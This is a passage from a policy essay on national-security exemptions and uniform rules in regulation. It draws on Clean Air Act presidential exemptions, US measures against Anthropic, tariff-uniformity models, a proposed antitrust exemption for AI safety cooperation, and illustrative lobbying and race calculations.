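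Experts disagree about how well those national rules will protect people. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would have little practical effect, because constitutions and other national laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answered that oversight usually starts only after a violation, and that the people affected are often unable to complain. Secrecy strengthens her objection, since people cannot complain about a system if they never learn it was used on them.

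### How civilian rules still affect the military

Armies buy much of their AI from companies that also sell to civilians, so civilian rules can affect them despite the exclusion. The Atlantic Council warns that these rules may change which products companies offer, raise their prices or delay them. It adds that court rulings on civilian AI could affect what security agencies can do. These effects can also be useful. If the ministry buys the hospital's version of the triage system, it gets a product whose maker has had to check the training data.

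The size of the effect depends on whether a duty changes the model or only its documentation. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over this among researchers who study whether EU rules influence other countries. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and provide more paperwork in Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much.

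A civilian rule that requires developers to make a model more reliable also benefits military customers, because every buyer gets the more reliable model. A rule that requires a written report doesn't help an army unless it asks for the report. But a military customer may not want every safeguard. If civilian rules led a developer to train its model to refuse help with cyberattacks, a defence ministry could pay for a version without that training. Civilian rules will probably affect military AI most where both kinds of customer want the same thing, such as accuracy, and least where a safeguard interferes with a military task.

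The Atlantic Council wants defence officials and their suppliers to take a larger part in debates about civilian AI rules. If they do, security ministries may lobby over the obligations on ordinary commercial products as well as the exclusion for their own uses.

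## National security as a ground for exempting single companies

Governments also use national security to exempt private companies whose customers are mostly civilians. The best-documented example comes from American air-pollution law. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers hazardous pollutants such as mercury, benzene and ethylene oxide. Paragraph (i)(4) lets the president exempt a plant from any of the section's standards for up to two years if he determines "that the technology to implement such standard is not available" and that the exemption is in the national-security interests of the United States. He must report each exemption to Congress, but he doesn't have to consult the EPA or hold a hearing. He can also extend an exemption for up to two more years, according to the EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*.

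### From an unused clause to 202 exemptions

Congress wrote this provision in 1970, and no president used it for 55 years, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the environmental groups now suing over it. On 12 March 2025 the EPA invited companies to request exemptions from nine rules that the Biden administration had issued the year before. Companies had until the end of the month to explain by email why their plants met the two conditions. The invitation covered more than 500 facilities, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump Administration Handed Out Sweeping Free Passes to Pollute* (2026), which analyses records the group obtained through a lawsuit.

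President Trump signed the first proclamation on 8 April 2025 and six more by the end of November.

| Proclamation | Plants exempted | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| April and July 2025 | 71 coal power plants | About a third |
| July 2025 | 50 chemical plants | About a quarter |
| July 2025 | Plants that sterilise medical equipment | Nearly half |
| July 2025 | Plants that process taconite, an iron ore | All |
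| October 2025 | One copper smelter | One of two |
| November 2025 | Coke ovens, which make fuel for steelworks | All |
| July 2026 | 20 more chemical plants | About a third, with the first 50 |

The 2026 proclamation came days before the chemical rule's first deadlines, as Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration gives 20 more facilities a break from hazardous air pollution* (2026) reports. By late October 2026 the president had exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, and about 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of them, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Political Wire's *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (2026).

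### What the companies wrote

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained at least 3,000 pages of emails to and from the EPA's inbox and published its findings in May 2026. One exemption request came from Scrubgrass Reclamation Company, which burns coal waste at a power plant in Pennsylvania and uses much of the electricity to mine bitcoin. Its asset manager wrote that keeping compliance costs low was important "for the security of the United States". The president approved the request 11 days later.

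Other companies gave more detailed reasons. Formosa Plastics said it needed more time to design and install equipment, and that plastic from its Louisiana plant was important to national security because manufacturers use it in products such as blood bags. Freeport-McMoRan, which owns the exempted copper smelter in Arizona, argued that the new rule would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars and reduce emissions very little. The EPA had estimated that the rule would cut toxic metal emissions from copper smelters by nearly half.

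Two trade groups requested a blanket exemption for about 640 member companies, but the administration decided that each company had to make its own request. The EPA told ProPublica that it played no part in the decisions and only forwarded the emails to the White House. A political appointee who had worked for a utility and a petrochemicals trade group helped set up the inbox. The proclamations contained several mistakes, and one appears to exempt a plant in Alabama that may not exist.

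ProPublica found few signs that the president had refused anyone, although he had not announced decisions for three of the nine industries. The Environmental Defense Fund found that whenever a coal plant's owner asked for relief from any part of the mercury rule, the president exempted the plant from the whole rule for the full two years, even if the owner had asked for less. After the first proclamation, owners of other coal plants requested exemptions without claiming to meet the legal conditions, and they soon got them too.

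These results differ from those for the tariff exclusions that Fotak and colleagues studied, where officials rejected most requests and success was related to political donations. If officials approve nearly every request, an applicant has little need for connections. The unequal treatment here was mainly between companies that asked for an exemption and companies that had already paid to comply.

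### Whether the plants met the two conditions

The administration makes its case most clearly in the chemical-plant proclamation, *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security* (Federal Register, 2025). It states that the technology needed to meet the deadlines "does not exist in a commercially viable form". It argues that without relief, plants might have to close or make huge investments before anyone had shown that compliance was possible. The country would then depend more on foreign suppliers of chemicals used in semiconductors, medical sterilisation and defence systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Grants Regulatory Relief from Burdensome EPA Restrictions* similarly warns of electricity shortages if coal plants shut down.

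Some of this is reasonable. A device that works in a laboratory may not be "available" to a factory that has to install it within two years. Chemical plants also supply hospitals and armies, so a sudden closure could do real damage. But the proclamation makes a single finding for the whole list, even though it criticises the EPA for assuming that technology is equally available everywhere "despite significant variation in site conditions". That criticism is an argument for judging each plant separately.

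The evidence on coal plants is worse for the administration. The EPA estimated that only 33 of 275 coal plants would need upgrades to meet the rule's new limits on metals other than mercury. On that estimate, at least 38 of the 71 exempted plants could already meet those limits. The Environmental Defense Fund says that many of the owners admitted in their requests that they had the necessary controls. For chemical plants, NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump* points out that much of the rule requires better working practices, such as checking for leaks more often and repairing them promptly. The technology for that is hard to call unavailable, though the administration disputes whether some of the monitoring methods work at the necessary scale.

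Opponents sometimes overstate their case as well. NRDC says pollution from coal plants surged in 2025 because of the exemptions. But the coal rule's deadline was not until July 2027, so the exemptions had not yet freed any plant from a limit in force. Before then, they mainly let owners stop preparing. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the stricter coal standards. An executive at Ameren, which owns a large exempted plant in Missouri, said the exemption had spared customers "significant expenditures that ultimately proved unnecessary", according to HPPR's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits* (2026).

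### The lawsuits

Community and environmental groups have filed five lawsuits. The first challenges the coal exemptions. Judge Paul Friedman put it on hold in September 2025 while the EPA reconsidered the rule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. If the EPA repealed the rule, no one would need an exemption from it. The other four lawsuits concern chemical plants, coke ovens, taconite plants and sterilisers. A court in Washington joined them in March 2026 to settle their shared legal questions, and they were still pending in May.

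The government has asked the court to dismiss these cases without deciding whether the technology was available. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act lists the decisions that courts may review and that the president's exemptions are not among them. It adds that a court can't order the president to withdraw a discretionary decision, and that it can't order the EPA to stop carrying out the exemptions, because they take effect without any action by the agency. The department says that if judges do review the exemptions, they should ask only whether the president plainly exceeded his powers, and should leave the facts about technology and security to him.

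The department says Congress is supposed to provide the check instead, since the president must report every exemption to it. His report on the first 50 chemical plants, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Proclamation Regarding New Source Performance Standards for the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturing* (2025), largely repeats the proclamation. It lists the plants but gives no evidence about any individual one, so a member of Congress could not tell from it whether a particular plant met the conditions.

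In May 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate's environment committee, where his party is in the minority, wrote to 17 companies to ask how they had obtained coal exemptions. *Whitehouse Probes Corrupt Toxic Chemical Exemptions Won by Coal Polluters*, from the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, also describes his bill to repeal the exemption power and require a two-thirds vote in Congress before the president could use three similar powers.

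Courts don't always accept a claim of urgent national need. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Energy Department could not use emergency powers to keep an old Michigan coal plant open. CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open* reports that all three judges found no emergency within the meaning of the law. That order came from a department under a different statute, whereas in section 112 Congress gave the decision to the president himself, which makes it harder for a judge to overrule.

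### Why so many companies asked

Applying cost very little compared with what an exemption could save. Suppose a plant must spend $200 million on new controls and can borrow at 6%. A two-year delay would save it about $22 million. If the government also has an even chance of repealing the rule during the delay, the average saving rises to about $111 million. A request that takes $5,000 of a lawyer's time would then be worth sending even with a 1 in 20,000 chance of success.

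Applicants also ran little risk of being proved wrong. "National security" is a broad enough term that companies could invoke it for blood bags and bitcoin mining, and no independent expert had to check either claim. The president alone decided, and he didn't have to publish his reasons for choosing one plant over another. If a court accepts the Justice Department's arguments, judges won't examine those reasons either. Each of these features would matter less on its own. For example, a president with sole authority would find it harder to exempt a bitcoin miner's power plant if he had to publish evidence that no suitable pollution controls existed.

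AI rules have some of the same features. The EU AI Act also uses the broad ground of national security, but no single official grants the exclusion, and courts can decide what it covers. California and New York set numerical thresholds, including revenue, which a company can't change by emailing a request. The federal testing framework is closer to the Clean Air Act exemption, because one official decides which models it covers and outsiders can't read it. This discretion matters less for now because participation is voluntary. But if Congress made the tests compulsory and kept the rest of the design, a developer could ask that official to treat its model as less capable than a rival's, and the rival couldn't check the decision.

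### Competition with China as a reason for relief

In AI, the national-security case for exemptions usually rests on competition with China. Its supporters argue that safety duties slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors. The country with the best models could find weaknesses in the other's computer networks first and might gain a lasting military advantage. Safety duties could make the world less safe if they helped a less careful developer take the lead.

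A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% if American developers lead and 5% if a less careful Chinese developer leads. Without safety duties, the Chinese developer has a 20% chance of leading, so the overall risk is 2.6%. Now suppose that safety duties halve the American risk to 1% but also slow American developers down. If the Chinese developer's chance of leading rises to 30%, the overall risk falls to 2.2%, and the duties are worth having. If it rises to 50%, the overall risk rises to 3%. The duties increase the overall risk once the Chinese developer's chance of leading passes 40%.

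The case for an exemption therefore depends on how much the duties slow developers down. A 30-day test before release delays the product, but researchers can work on the next model in the meantime, so the company falls behind by a month at most. A duty that slowed the research itself would be more serious. If it added a month to every generation of models, a company would lose a six-month lead after six generations. Most of the duties in California's law are to publish documents and report incidents, which should take far less than a month.

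Gilad Abiri, a law professor, rejects the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that technological leads don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and he sees no sense in giving up lasting protections for such a brief advantage. He also argues that good regulation can help innovation, because companies invest more readily when they know the rules. Finally, he says that deregulation makes a country less secure by giving its adversaries better tools for propaganda, making biological weapons easier to build and eventually leading companies to release systems that nobody can control.

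The figures on the shrinking gap support Abiri only in part. A small difference in test scores could still represent several months of work, and a short lead could matter a lot if the leading models speed up the development of their successors. If they don't, competitors will soon catch up and the lead will have made little difference. Experts disagree about how much AI will accelerate AI research.

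His claim about innovation is less convincing as a general rule. His example is environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Those standards increased demand for a product the companies could sell. Requiring companies to test a model for dangerous abilities may prevent a disaster, but it doesn't obviously bring them customers.

Abiri's best argument is about security. If an American developer released a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the attack would be just as deadly even if American models were ahead of Chinese ones. Supporters of deregulation would have to show that the lead prevents more harm than the lack of safeguards causes. They would also have to show that Chinese developers are unregulated, which is not quite true. China requires security assessments for many public AI services, although its rules mostly concern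 political content.

Even if the argument about China is right, it justifies relief for American developers in general. It justifies exempting one company and not its American rivals only if that company is unusually important to the country's lead. An official who can grant individual exemptions would have to judge whether it is, and every applicant could claim to be. The coal-waste company had little difficulty connecting its costs to national security, and an AI developer with government customers would find it much easier.

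### Measures against Anthropic

Officials can also use national security to burden one company and not its competitors. The American government did this to Anthropic twice in 2026.

The first dispute was over a military contract. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department said it did not intend to use the models for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. In a public statement for the company, Amodei said that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values.

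On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies with links to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as its government contracts, and the company challenged it in court.

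The government had a legitimate interest in choosing its suppliers, and an army may reasonably refuse a product whose conditions it doesn't accept. The government could have done this by ending the contract. It went further and discouraged other companies from using Anthropic's models, which is harder to justify by a disagreement over contract terms.

The second measure, the June export controls on two Anthropic models, affected the company's ordinary customers. The government later worked with Anthropic on the models' security, which suggests that officials were worried about how well the company had protected the models. This is a more direct safety concern than the one in February. Export controls give officials much of the discretion that section 112 gives the president. The executive branch decides whom the controls cover, and Congress has excluded most of these decisions from ordinary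 judicial review.

Epstein warned that companies come to depend on officials' goodwill when officials can grant selective relief. The threat of selective punishment has the same effect. A developer that depends on government contracts or export permission may hesitate to criticise the administration's AI policy or to refuse a test that is officially voluntary. A safety law that imposed the same duties on every developer would not remove this pressure, because the February and June measures relied on powers over government purchasing and exports that such a law would leave in place.

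## Why one rule for all can reduce lobbying

A law that gives every developer the same duties would leave officials' other powers in place, but it might still give companies less reason to lobby for relief from the law itself. Economists developed this argument most fully for import tariffs. In the 1980s the World Bank encouraged developing countries to replace their many tariff rates with something close to a single rate. This advice has little support in conventional economics. For example, a government that needs tariff revenue does least damage by setting higher rates on goods that people will keep buying when prices rise. In *Political-Economy Arguments for a Uniform Tariff*, Panagariya and Rodrik (1991) looked instead for a political justification.

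### The tariff model

A tariff raises the price of imports, which lets domestic producers charge more too. Panagariya and Rodrik imagine a small country with n industries that compete with imports. The owners of each industry can hire people to lobby for a higher tariff, and the government is too weak to refuse them. It can only decide in advance whether tariffs may differ between industries or must be the same for all.

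If tariffs may differ between industries, an industry that spends e dollars on lobbying gets a tariff of g(e). More lobbying always raises the tariff, but each extra dollar raises it by less than the one before. The industry's gain from an extra dollar is its output multiplied by the resulting increase in the tariff, and it keeps spending until this gain falls to a dollar. Every industry can gain this way, so they all lobby.

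If all industries must get the same tariff, the rate is h(E), where E is the total they spend on lobbying. Panagariya and Rodrik assume that h(E) = g(E/n), where n is the number of industries and g(x) is the tariff one industry could win for itself by spending x. With ten industries, it takes $10 million of lobbying to give all of them the tariff that one could have won for itself with $1 million.

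Under the uniform tariff, only one industry lobbies. An extra dollar raises the common rate by the same amount whoever spends it, but the industry with the largest output gains most from the increase. That industry spends until another dollar would bring it exactly a dollar. At that point, another dollar would bring any smaller industry less than a dollar, so the others spend nothing and get the tariff for free. The large industry also spends less than it would on a tariff of its own, because each dollar now adds less to the rate. Panagariya and Rodrik have to assume this last point, but it holds for many ordinary functions, including the square root.

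*The Economics and Politics of Uniform Tariffs* (Panagariya, 1996) explains that a uniform tariff rule turns a tariff from a private good into a public one, meaning that every industry gets the benefit, whichever one pays for the lobbying. In the model, the uniform tariff falls towards zero as the number of industries grows.

With only a few industries, a uniform tariff can leave the country worse off, because the rate that a large industry wins also goes to small industries that would have won much less on their own. Panagariya doubts that this happens often with tariffs. The risk is more serious in AI, where a few large companies have most of the money at stake and many small ones would share any relief the large ones won.

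### Input costs and future governments

Panagariya and Rodrik also argue that a uniform tariff can reduce lobbying because companies buy things from one another. Suppose a furniture industry sells $100 million of goods and spends $60 million on imported timber that nobody produces at home. A 10% tariff on furniture alone would bring the industry up to $10 million. If timber must carry the same tariff, the industry's costs rise by $6 million and it gains at most $4 million, so it has less reason to lobby.

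The effect reverses if exporters are the main users of the imported material. A tariff on the material then lowers the wages exporters can pay, and industries that compete with imports benefit from cheaper labour. Those industries therefore lobby for a higher tariff than they would without the uniform rule. A government can prevent this by refunding the tariff to exporters, but Panagariya and Rodrik warn that the refund breaks the uniform rule and may encourage other industries to demand exceptions.

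The argument about input costs probably counts against uniform relief in AI. A tariff makes a supplier's product more expensive, while relief from a safety duty usually makes it cheaper to produce. If a company sold medical software built on another developer's model, relief for both could lower its own costs and the price it pays for the model. The company might object if it relied on the developer's safety tests, but on cost alone it would lobby harder for relief that covered both than for relief that covered only itself.

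Panagariya and Rodrik's remaining argument concerns a government that distrusts its successor. Suppose the next government will value a favoured industry's output at 20% above its world price. With separate tariffs, it will give that industry a 20% tariff and other industries none. With a uniform tariff, it must also protect an industry it doesn't care about. The government in the model then chooses a tariff of 10% if both industries would expand equally in response to a tariff. The economic damage from a tariff grows with the square of its rate (Tarr 2000, *On the Design of Tariff Policy*), so a 10% tariff on everything does about half as much damage as a 20% tariff on half of all goods.

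A legislature could require that any relief from a safety rule apply equally to all firms, to stop a later government from exempting only a national champion. The later government would then have to exempt the champion's foreign rivals too. But it could repeal the requirement with an ordinary majority, unless the requirement was in the constitution.

Panagariya and Rodrik conclude that none of their three arguments makes an "airtight" case for uniformity, and they repeat this in the journal version, *Political-Economy Arguments for a Uniform Tariff* (1993). They would decide case by case, after checking that lobbying or favouritism is the problem. Panagariya later suggested that two to four tariff rates might be better than one, and complained that supporters of uniformity were too ready to allow their own favourite exceptions. Tarr replies that industries still lobby to get into a higher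 band when there are several rates. The revenue thresholds in California and New York create similar bands for AI developers.

### The same argument for four AI developers

A small example shows how the argument might work for safety duties. Its numbers are illustrative, not taken from Panagariya and Rodrik, and it leaves out any advantage a developer gains from being exempt while its rivals are not. Four developers can lobby for relief from a testing duty. Each unit of relief saves developer A $10 million, B $9 million, C $8 million and D $7 million.

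If officials can grant relief to each developer separately, a developer that spends $e million on lobbying gets √e units of relief. A's net gain in millions of dollars is 10√e − e, which is highest when A spends $25 million and gets five units of relief, worth $50 million. By the same calculation, B spends $20.25 million, C $16 million and D $12.25 million, so the four spend a total of $73.5 million.

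When relief is extended equally to all developers, total lobbying spending of $E million gives each of them √(E/4) units. If A lobbies alone, its net gain is now 10√(E/4) − E, which is highest when it spends $6.25 million. At that point, another dollar of lobbying would return only 90 cents to B, 80 cents to C and 70 cents to D, so those three spend nothing. Each developer gets 1.25 units of relief.

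The result changes if the four lobby together. Each unit of relief is worth $34 million to them as a group, so they maximise 34√(E/4) − E and spend $72.25 million.

| | Separate relief | Equal extension, A lobbies alone | Equal extension, all lobby together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spent on lobbying | $73.5 million | $6.25 million | $72.25 million |
| Relief for A | 5 units | 1.25 units | 4.25 units |
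| Relief for B | 4.5 units | 1.25 units | 4.25 units |
| Relief for C | 4 units | 1.25 units | 4.25 units |
| Relief for D | 3.5 units | 1.25 units | 4.25 units |
| Combined gain after lobbying costs | $73.5 million | $36.25 million | $72.25 million |

When the developers lobby together, they win the same total relief as they did separately, 17 units, and spend almost as much. Extending relief equally to all developers therefore reduces lobbying only if they don't cooperate.

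The four developers may well fail to cooperate, because each would like the others to pay. If they shared the cost in proportion to their stakes, D would pay about $14.9 million and come out ahead by about the same amount. If D refused and the other three lobbied without it, they would still win 3.375 units of relief, and D would gain $23.6 million without paying anything. Developers also want different things. Anthropic, for example, opposed the campaign for open models that Nvidia supported.

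But four companies can cooperate more easily than four hundred, because they can see who has not paid and refuse to contribute unless everyone does. Even A and B alone could nearly double the relief, to about 2.4 units. If there were 40 developers and A's stake stayed the same, A acting alone would spend only $625,000 and win an eighth of a unit. Frontier AI has far fewer than 40 developers, so free-riding is not a reliable limit on lobbying there.

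The example also assumes that relief for all four developers costs four times as much to win as relief for one. General relief is probably harder to get, much as repeal is harder to get than a narrow exemption. But if it cost no more than relief for one, A would spend $25 million, as it did before, and all four developers would get five units of relief. Lobbying would still fall by about two-thirds, but the developers would get more relief and the public less protection than under separate exemptions.

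### The proposed antitrust exemption for AI companies

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt some safety cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The exemption was meant to help developers cooperate, a purpose unrelated to lobbying.

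The sponsors want developers to respond together to security threats, especially foreign companies that copy American models through distillation. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, says Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. It argues that developers are usually the first to notice such attacks, but legal uncertainty discourages them from working with competitors.

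The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about a list of serious risks, including stolen models, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for that purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. The government would have to withhold the notices from the public, so a smaller developer could not look up what its larger rivals had agreed.

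The bill doesn't cover lobbying, and companies don't need an exemption to lobby together, because antitrust law has generally allowed competitors to petition the government jointly since a Supreme Court decision in 1961. The bill could still help them do so, because executives who meet regularly to discuss stolen models may find it easier to agree on a position about testing duties. Some developers might not be at those meetings. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has no start-ups among its members and does not include SpaceXAI.

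The proposal divided people who agree that companies should cooperate on safety. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists Google, a software trade association and several AI safety groups among the supporters. Amodei also called for a narrow waiver, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company did not think it needed one for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

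Antitrust officials were more suspicious. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that large companies might use the two together to keep out competitors. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

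The sponsors tried to pass their exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a place for it earlier in the year (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Members of Congress were still pushing for additions to the bill in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

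### The generality principle

In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), the economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton propose adding a "generality principle" to the constitution, which would prevent a majority from passing laws that favour its own members over everyone else. A legislature could still choose between a strict rule and a lenient one, but the rule would have to apply to everyone.

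Suppose two industries take turns controlling the legislature, and each suffers from the other's pollution. If both have to install pollution controls, each gains $5 million a year. If neither does, each gains $3 million. If only one has to, the exempt industry gains $8 million and the other gains nothing. When exemptions are allowed, whichever industry is in power will exempt itself and regulate the other, so each gains $8 million over two years. If the legislature must regulate both industries or neither, both prefer to be regulated, and each gains $10 million over two years.

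The principle helps outsiders only if the industries' interests match theirs. If most of the pollution harmed people in another country, both industries might prefer no controls at all, and they could choose that without treating anyone unequally.

The philosopher and economist Anthony de Jasay objected in *On Treating Like Cases Alike*, his 1999 review of the book, that somebody has to decide which cases are alike. No two companies are identical, so a legislature must choose which differences matter, and a majority can choose the ones that suit it. A law that exempted "every developer that trained a model in France before 2024" would be general in form but might help only one or two companies.

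Under a constitutional rule, a court could reject categories unrelated to a law's purpose. It would probably reject a category for models trained in France, since training a model there does not make it safer. Other distinctions are harder to judge. There are real safety arguments for treating small models differently from large ones, or open models differently from closed ones, but some companies also profit from each distinction. Companies would still lobby over how the law defines its categories, and judges would have to decide which definitions were reasonable.

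### Chile's uniform tariff

Chile has tested a uniform rule for longer than almost any other country. In the early 1970s its tariffs ranged from zero to 750%, and it also limited the quantity of many imports. The military government that took power in 1973 abolished these limits and had cut almost all tariffs to 10% by 1979.

Some special treatment returned within about five years. During the debt crisis of the early 1980s, the government added temporary surcharges on some imports and variable charges on wheat, sugar and vegetable oil, which kept the prices of those three goods in Chile within a set range. The farm charges lasted much longer than the crisis, and Argentina won a case against them at the World Trade Organization in 2002. The government also raised the general tariff, which reached 35% in 1984, but it kept the rate uniform and had lowered it to 11% by 1991. The rule stopped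 most industries from getting their own rate, but it did not keep tariffs low in a crisis.

Chile's uniform tariff also survived the return to democracy in 1990. In 1998 the legislature considered a plan to cut it from 11% to 6%, one percentage point a year. Tarr reports that industry groups, including the manufacturers' federation SOFOFA, lobbied for the cut, and the legislature passed it. He concludes that the uniform tariff had led industrialists to see a lower rate as in their interest.

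This is good evidence that uniformity can change what companies ask for, but the free-rider model doesn't explain it well. SOFOFA speaks for many industries, so under the model it should have acted like the four developers lobbying together and asked for a higher tariff. The argument about input costs fits better. As Tarr explains, a higher uniform tariff makes companies pay more for imported materials and, by strengthening the currency, lowers what they earn from exports. AI developers might not have the same reason to hold back, since looser safety rules for their suppliers would usually reduce their own costs.

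Tarr also describes simulations of 13 countries, all of which would have gained from a uniform tariff. The simulations compare the economic damage from different sets of tariffs, so they don't test whether uniformity reduces lobbying. Tarr found that most countries still had very unequal tariffs in 2000, usually low on raw materials and high on finished goods. He attributes this pattern to lobbying by manufacturers, who want protection from competitors and cheap supplies.

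### The US Tax Reform Act of 1986

In 1986, the United States tried to remove special treatment from its income tax. Until then, the top rate for individuals was 50%, but deductions, credits and exclusions let many people with high incomes pay far less. The Tax Reform Act ended or limited many of these tax breaks and used the revenue to cut the top individual rate to 28% and the main corporate rate from 46% to 34%. Several large tax breaks survived, including those for mortgage interest and employer health insurance.

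| Tax break | Change in the 1986 Act | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tax on profits from selling long-held assets | Ended | Partly returned in 1991; Congress expanded it in 1997 |
| Deduction for state sales taxes | Ended | Congress restored it in 2004, as an alternative to deducting state income taxes |
| Deduction for interest on personal loans | Phased out by 1991 | Returned for student loans in 1998 and some car loans in 2025 |
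| General tax credit for business investment | Ended | Did not return, but Congress allowed faster write-offs for equipment from 2002 |
| Use of losses from tax shelters to offset other income | Restricted | Mostly still restricted |

The Act also contained new exemptions from the start. Members of Congress added hundreds of transitional rules for particular companies and projects. Some were ordinary grandfathering of earlier investments, but the drafters often hid the beneficiaries' names behind general wording. One rule applied to a company incorporated on 13 June 1917 with its principal place of business in Bartlesville, Oklahoma. Only Phillips Petroleum fit that description, so the rule is an example of de Jasay's general category with one member.

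Lower rates made tax breaks less valuable for a while. When the top rate was 50%, a $100 deduction saved a taxpayer up to $50. After the 1986 tax reform cut the top rate to 28%, the same deduction saved at most $28. In 1993 Congress raised the top rate to 39.6% to reduce the budget deficit, which made that deduction worth 41% more than it had been at 28%. The lower tax on profits from asset sales also became more valuable, because its maximum rate stayed at 28%.

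### Why Chile's rule held up better

The 1986 tax reform did not require Congress to extend later tax breaks to everyone, so an industry that won a new deduction could keep the whole benefit. In Chile, an industry that wanted more protection had to persuade the government either to raise the tariff rate for everyone or to break the rule openly, as the government did for wheat and sugar.

Exceptions are also easier to see in a tariff with one rate than in an income tax. If most goods are taxed at 11% and sugar is taxed at a higher rate, sugar's special treatment is obvious. An income tax has to define income, which takes thousands of decisions about what counts as a business expense or when an investment has lost its value, so a tax break can easily look like another technical correction.

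The two countries' political systems mattered as well. Under Chile's constitution, only the president can propose changes to taxes, including tariffs. In the United States any member of the House can introduce a tax bill, and senators can amend it, so a company has far more people to lobby. Chile also adopted its uniform tariff under a dictatorship that industries could not easily oppose. The tariff's survival after Chile became a democracy is better evidence that a uniform rule can reduce lobbying, but one country's experience isn't enough to separate the effect of the rule from that of the president's control over taxes.

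An AI safety law is more like an income tax than a tariff, because its duties to test models, secure them and report incidents cannot share a single rate, and lawmakers must define what counts as a frontier model or a serious incident. Suppose only one developer sells a model that can run unsupervised for several days, and the law requires tests of how such models behave on long tasks. If regulators shortened the longest test from a week to an hour, the change would apply to every developer, but only that company would save money. A rule that any relief must apply to all developers would not prevent this, because the shorter test already meets it.

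## Why an exemption is worth more when rivals are bound

In most of the lobbying examples so far, the value of an exemption was the compliance costs it saved. In a race to release the best model, an exemption also saves the developer time, which helps most when its rivals still have to follow the rule. This is the main objection to the claim that uniform rules remove the incentive to seek exemptions.

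### A race between four developers

Suppose four developers compete for a prize of $100 million, and each one's chance of winning is its speed divided by the combined speed of all four. A safety rule holds a developer to speed 1, while an exempt developer moves at speed 2. These numbers are illustrative and are not from a published model. If the rule binds all four, each has a 25% chance of winning and an expected prize of $25 million. If officials exempt only one, its chance rises to 40% and its expected prize to $40 million. The exemption is worth $15 million to that developer, plus any compliance costs it saves.

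| Rivals already exempt | Expected prize while bound | Expected prize once exempt | Value of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $40 million | $15 million |
| One | $20 million | $33.3 million | $13.3 million |
| Two | $16.7 million | $28.6 million | $11.9 million |
| Three | $14.3 million | $25 million | $10.7 million |

An exemption is worth having in every row, so each developer has a reason to seek one whatever the others do. If all four succeed, each is back at $25 million, minus what it spent on lobbying, and the public loses the rule's protection.

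If the law covered only one of the four developers, an exemption would be worth $10.7 million to that developer. If it covered all four, being the only one exempt would be worth $15 million. Uniform coverage can therefore raise the value of an exemption by 40%, as long as officials can still grant relief to one company at a time. If they had to extend any relief to all four, each developer's expected prize would be $25 million whether all were bound or all were exempt, so an exemption would bring no competitive gain. It would still save compliance costs, but the free-rider problem discourages each developer from paying to win that saving for everyone.

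The value of an exemption depends on the number of bound rivals only if there are at least three developers. With two, an exemption is worth $16.7 million whether or not the rival is bound. It takes a developer from $50 million to $66.7 million if the rival is bound, and from $33.3 million to $50 million if the rival is already exempt.

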